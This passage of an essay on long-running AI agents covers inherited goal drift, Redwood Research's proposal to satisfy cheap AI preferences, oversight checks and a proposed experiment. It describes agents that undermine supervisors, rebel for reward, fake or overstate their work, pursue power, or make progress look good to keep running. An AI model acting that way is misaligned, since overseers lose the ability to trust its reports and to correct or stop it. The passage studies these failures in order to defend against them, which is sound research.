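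In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, this time with profit as the main goal. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted, but the others kept to the goal almost perfectly through 30 steps of pressure to abandon it. They then gave each model the full record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the model take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

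In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first spent 32 steps on an intermediate goal and then ten more steps failing to switch back properly. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares. With only ten runs per test, small differences between models mean little, but the results suggest that a good agent can inherit bad habits from a weaker one.

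Long runs also leave more time for rare failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop from which it rarely recovers. If an agent has a 1% chance of such a breakdown each day, it has a 26% chance of at least one over 30 days.

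### Giving an agent what it wants

If an agent mainly wants a high score, its developers could give it one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for any unintended want that takes little to satisfy. An agent that can get its score only by cheating has a reason to undermine the people who supervise it. Under the proposal, developers would give the agent nearly everything it wants after each task, unless it was caught acting dangerously. If the agent literally wants reward, developers could compute a training update with full reward and never apply the update to the model in use.

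To find the right payment, developers would offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of the cheap reward it wants most. If it lost the gamble, it would get the same outcome as an agent caught rebelling. They would adjust the payment until the agent had no preference between the two options. An agent that fully trusted them to pay would then rebel for cheap rewards only if its chance of success was above 99%. If it thought there was a 90% chance that they would pay, the threshold would fall to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

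This could work for an agent that wants a progress score, because a score is easy to give, but not for one that wants progress itself. Nobody can give it a proof of an open conjecture, and an agent that wants to understand a field will always want to understand more.

The most serious objection is that the agent may also have ambitious wants. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent with 90% easily satisfied wants and 10% ambitious ones, such as gaining power. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the agent directs all its remaining effort at the ambitious ones. It could still lose what developers give it, which would make it more cautious. But developers would need good evidence that nearly all its unintended wants were easy to satisfy, and that is much harder to establish than the existence of a few such wants. Redwood Research accepts that this could decisively count against the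 method in some cases, and recommends the method mainly for early agents that are too weak to take control.

An agent with a guaranteed score might also work less hard. A bonus for good work could help, but it would bring back some of the incentive to fake work that nobody can check well. Finding out what an agent wants may be harder still. In the essay, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice of this kind and mostly denied having such preferences. A follow-up, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, suggests using training to direct the effects of faulty rewards into one relatively harmless motive.

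### What an overseer can check

Someone overseeing an agent's work on an open problem may have no final result to judge for months. Agents often overstate what they have done, yet most tests of goal drift accept an agent's own report that it has finished, according to *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026). An overseer can check intermediate results instead. For a conjecture, these could be lemmas that a proof checker accepts. For a survey, the overseer could compare a random sample of its claims with the papers it cites. A server should have failure records that the agent can't edit.

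The overseer should also count losses, such as lemmas the agent has withdrawn or files it has damaged. In the trading simulations, most of the drift was in shares that the agents hadn't sold, so a supervisor who checked only the latest purchases, and not the whole portfolio, would have missed it.

An agent that gives up on proving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and looks for a counterexample may be adapting sensibly rather than drifting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by requiring the agent to propose changes to its plan before making them. The overseer then needs to look into any unapproved change, whether or not it was a good idea.

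The findings of Menon and colleagues suggest that when a new agent takes over, it should receive the original goal and the checked results, but not the previous agent's full history. Leaving out the history might lose useful information about failed approaches, so someone should test whether the benefit is worth the loss.

Finally, the overseer can set a date on which the work stops unless a person renews it. This also guards against the procrastination paradox. But if the overseer extends the date whenever progress looks good, an agent that values continued operation has an incentive to make progress look good. It is safer to fix the date and budget in advance, or to base any extension on results that someone has checked without the agent's help.

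### Testing whether training on progress makes an agent value it

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a progress reward produces an agent that values progress, but the method of Højmark and colleagues could. Researchers would train several copies of a model on the same long tasks, rewarding some only for completion and others for both completion and progress. They would then use fictional documents to teach each trained model one of two opposite sets of beliefs about what graders and users want when time runs out on an unfinished task. Whether the agent then stopped or continued would indicate its aim.

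| What the agent aims at | Grader rewards progress, user wants it to stop | Grader rewards stopping, user wants more progress |
|---|---|---|
| A high score | continues | stops |
| What the user wants | stops | continues |
| Progress itself | continues | continues |

If training on progress makes agents value it, the models trained with the progress reward should continue more often than the other models under both sets of beliefs. The researchers would have to confirm that the models recall these beliefs during the task, because Højmark's team found low recall in some of their tests.

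An agent that carries on only out of habit would produce the same result, so the experiment needs a second part. Halfway through a new task, the experimenters could let the agent give its remaining computing budget to a faster agent that would make more progress. An agent that values progress should hand the budget over, while one that works only out of habit, or wants to keep running, should keep it.
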